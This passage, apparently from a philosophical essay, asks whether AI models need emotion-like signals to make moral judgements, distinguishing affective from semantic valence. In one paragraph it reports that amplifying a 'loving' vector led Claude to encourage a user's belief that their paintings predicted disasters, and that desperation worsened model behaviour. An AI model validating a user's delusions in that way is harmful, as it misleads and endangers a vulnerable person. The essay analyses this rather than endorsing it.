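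Critics can also draw on the distinction between *affective* and *semantic* valence, which Williams takes from the psychologists Itkes and Kron. Affective valence is an experience of something as pleasant or unpleasant, while semantic valence is stored knowledge that it is good or bad. A doctor knows that burns are painful without wincing at the word. If a model's vectors are semantic, they show that knowing about emotions helps with moral judgement, which nobody disputes. To support sentimentalism, researchers would have to show that moral judgement gets worse when they remove the emotion-like signals but leave the knowledge about emotions in place.

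Evidence from machines bears on some kinds of sentimentalism more than others. A model that judged well without feelings would refute the claim that any being must feel in order to judge well. But a model trained on trillions of words provides little evidence about whether children need emotion to learn right from wrong, because children learn from far less text. A sentimentalist could also define moral judgement as requiring feeling, which would rule out unfeeling machines as counterexamples by definition.

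### Three versions of the claim

The claim that models need something like emotion depends most on the human comparison. Its main support is that people who lose or lack certain emotional responses often behave badly, and it holds only if nothing else could serve the same function in a machine. Emotion-like signals can also make a model behave worse, as desperation did. Amplifying the "loving" vector led Claude to encourage a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters. A developer who wanted such signals would have to decide which ones to include, how strong to make them, and what should trigger them.

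The comparison with child development matters less to the claim that models need to learn concern and strength of response together. It suggested the claim, but showing that children learn the two together or in stages would not prove or disprove it for networks. The lantern experiment could test the claim without any assumption about infants, emotions or brain injuries.

The claim that models need a reliable link between what they detect and what they do hardly depends on how people develop. A smoke alarm with a perfect sensor is still unreliable if the wire to its siren is loose. The claim also leaves developers free to build the link with emotion-like signals, paired examples, deliberation or a separate monitor. The same tests of severity and wording will show whether the link is reliable in each case.
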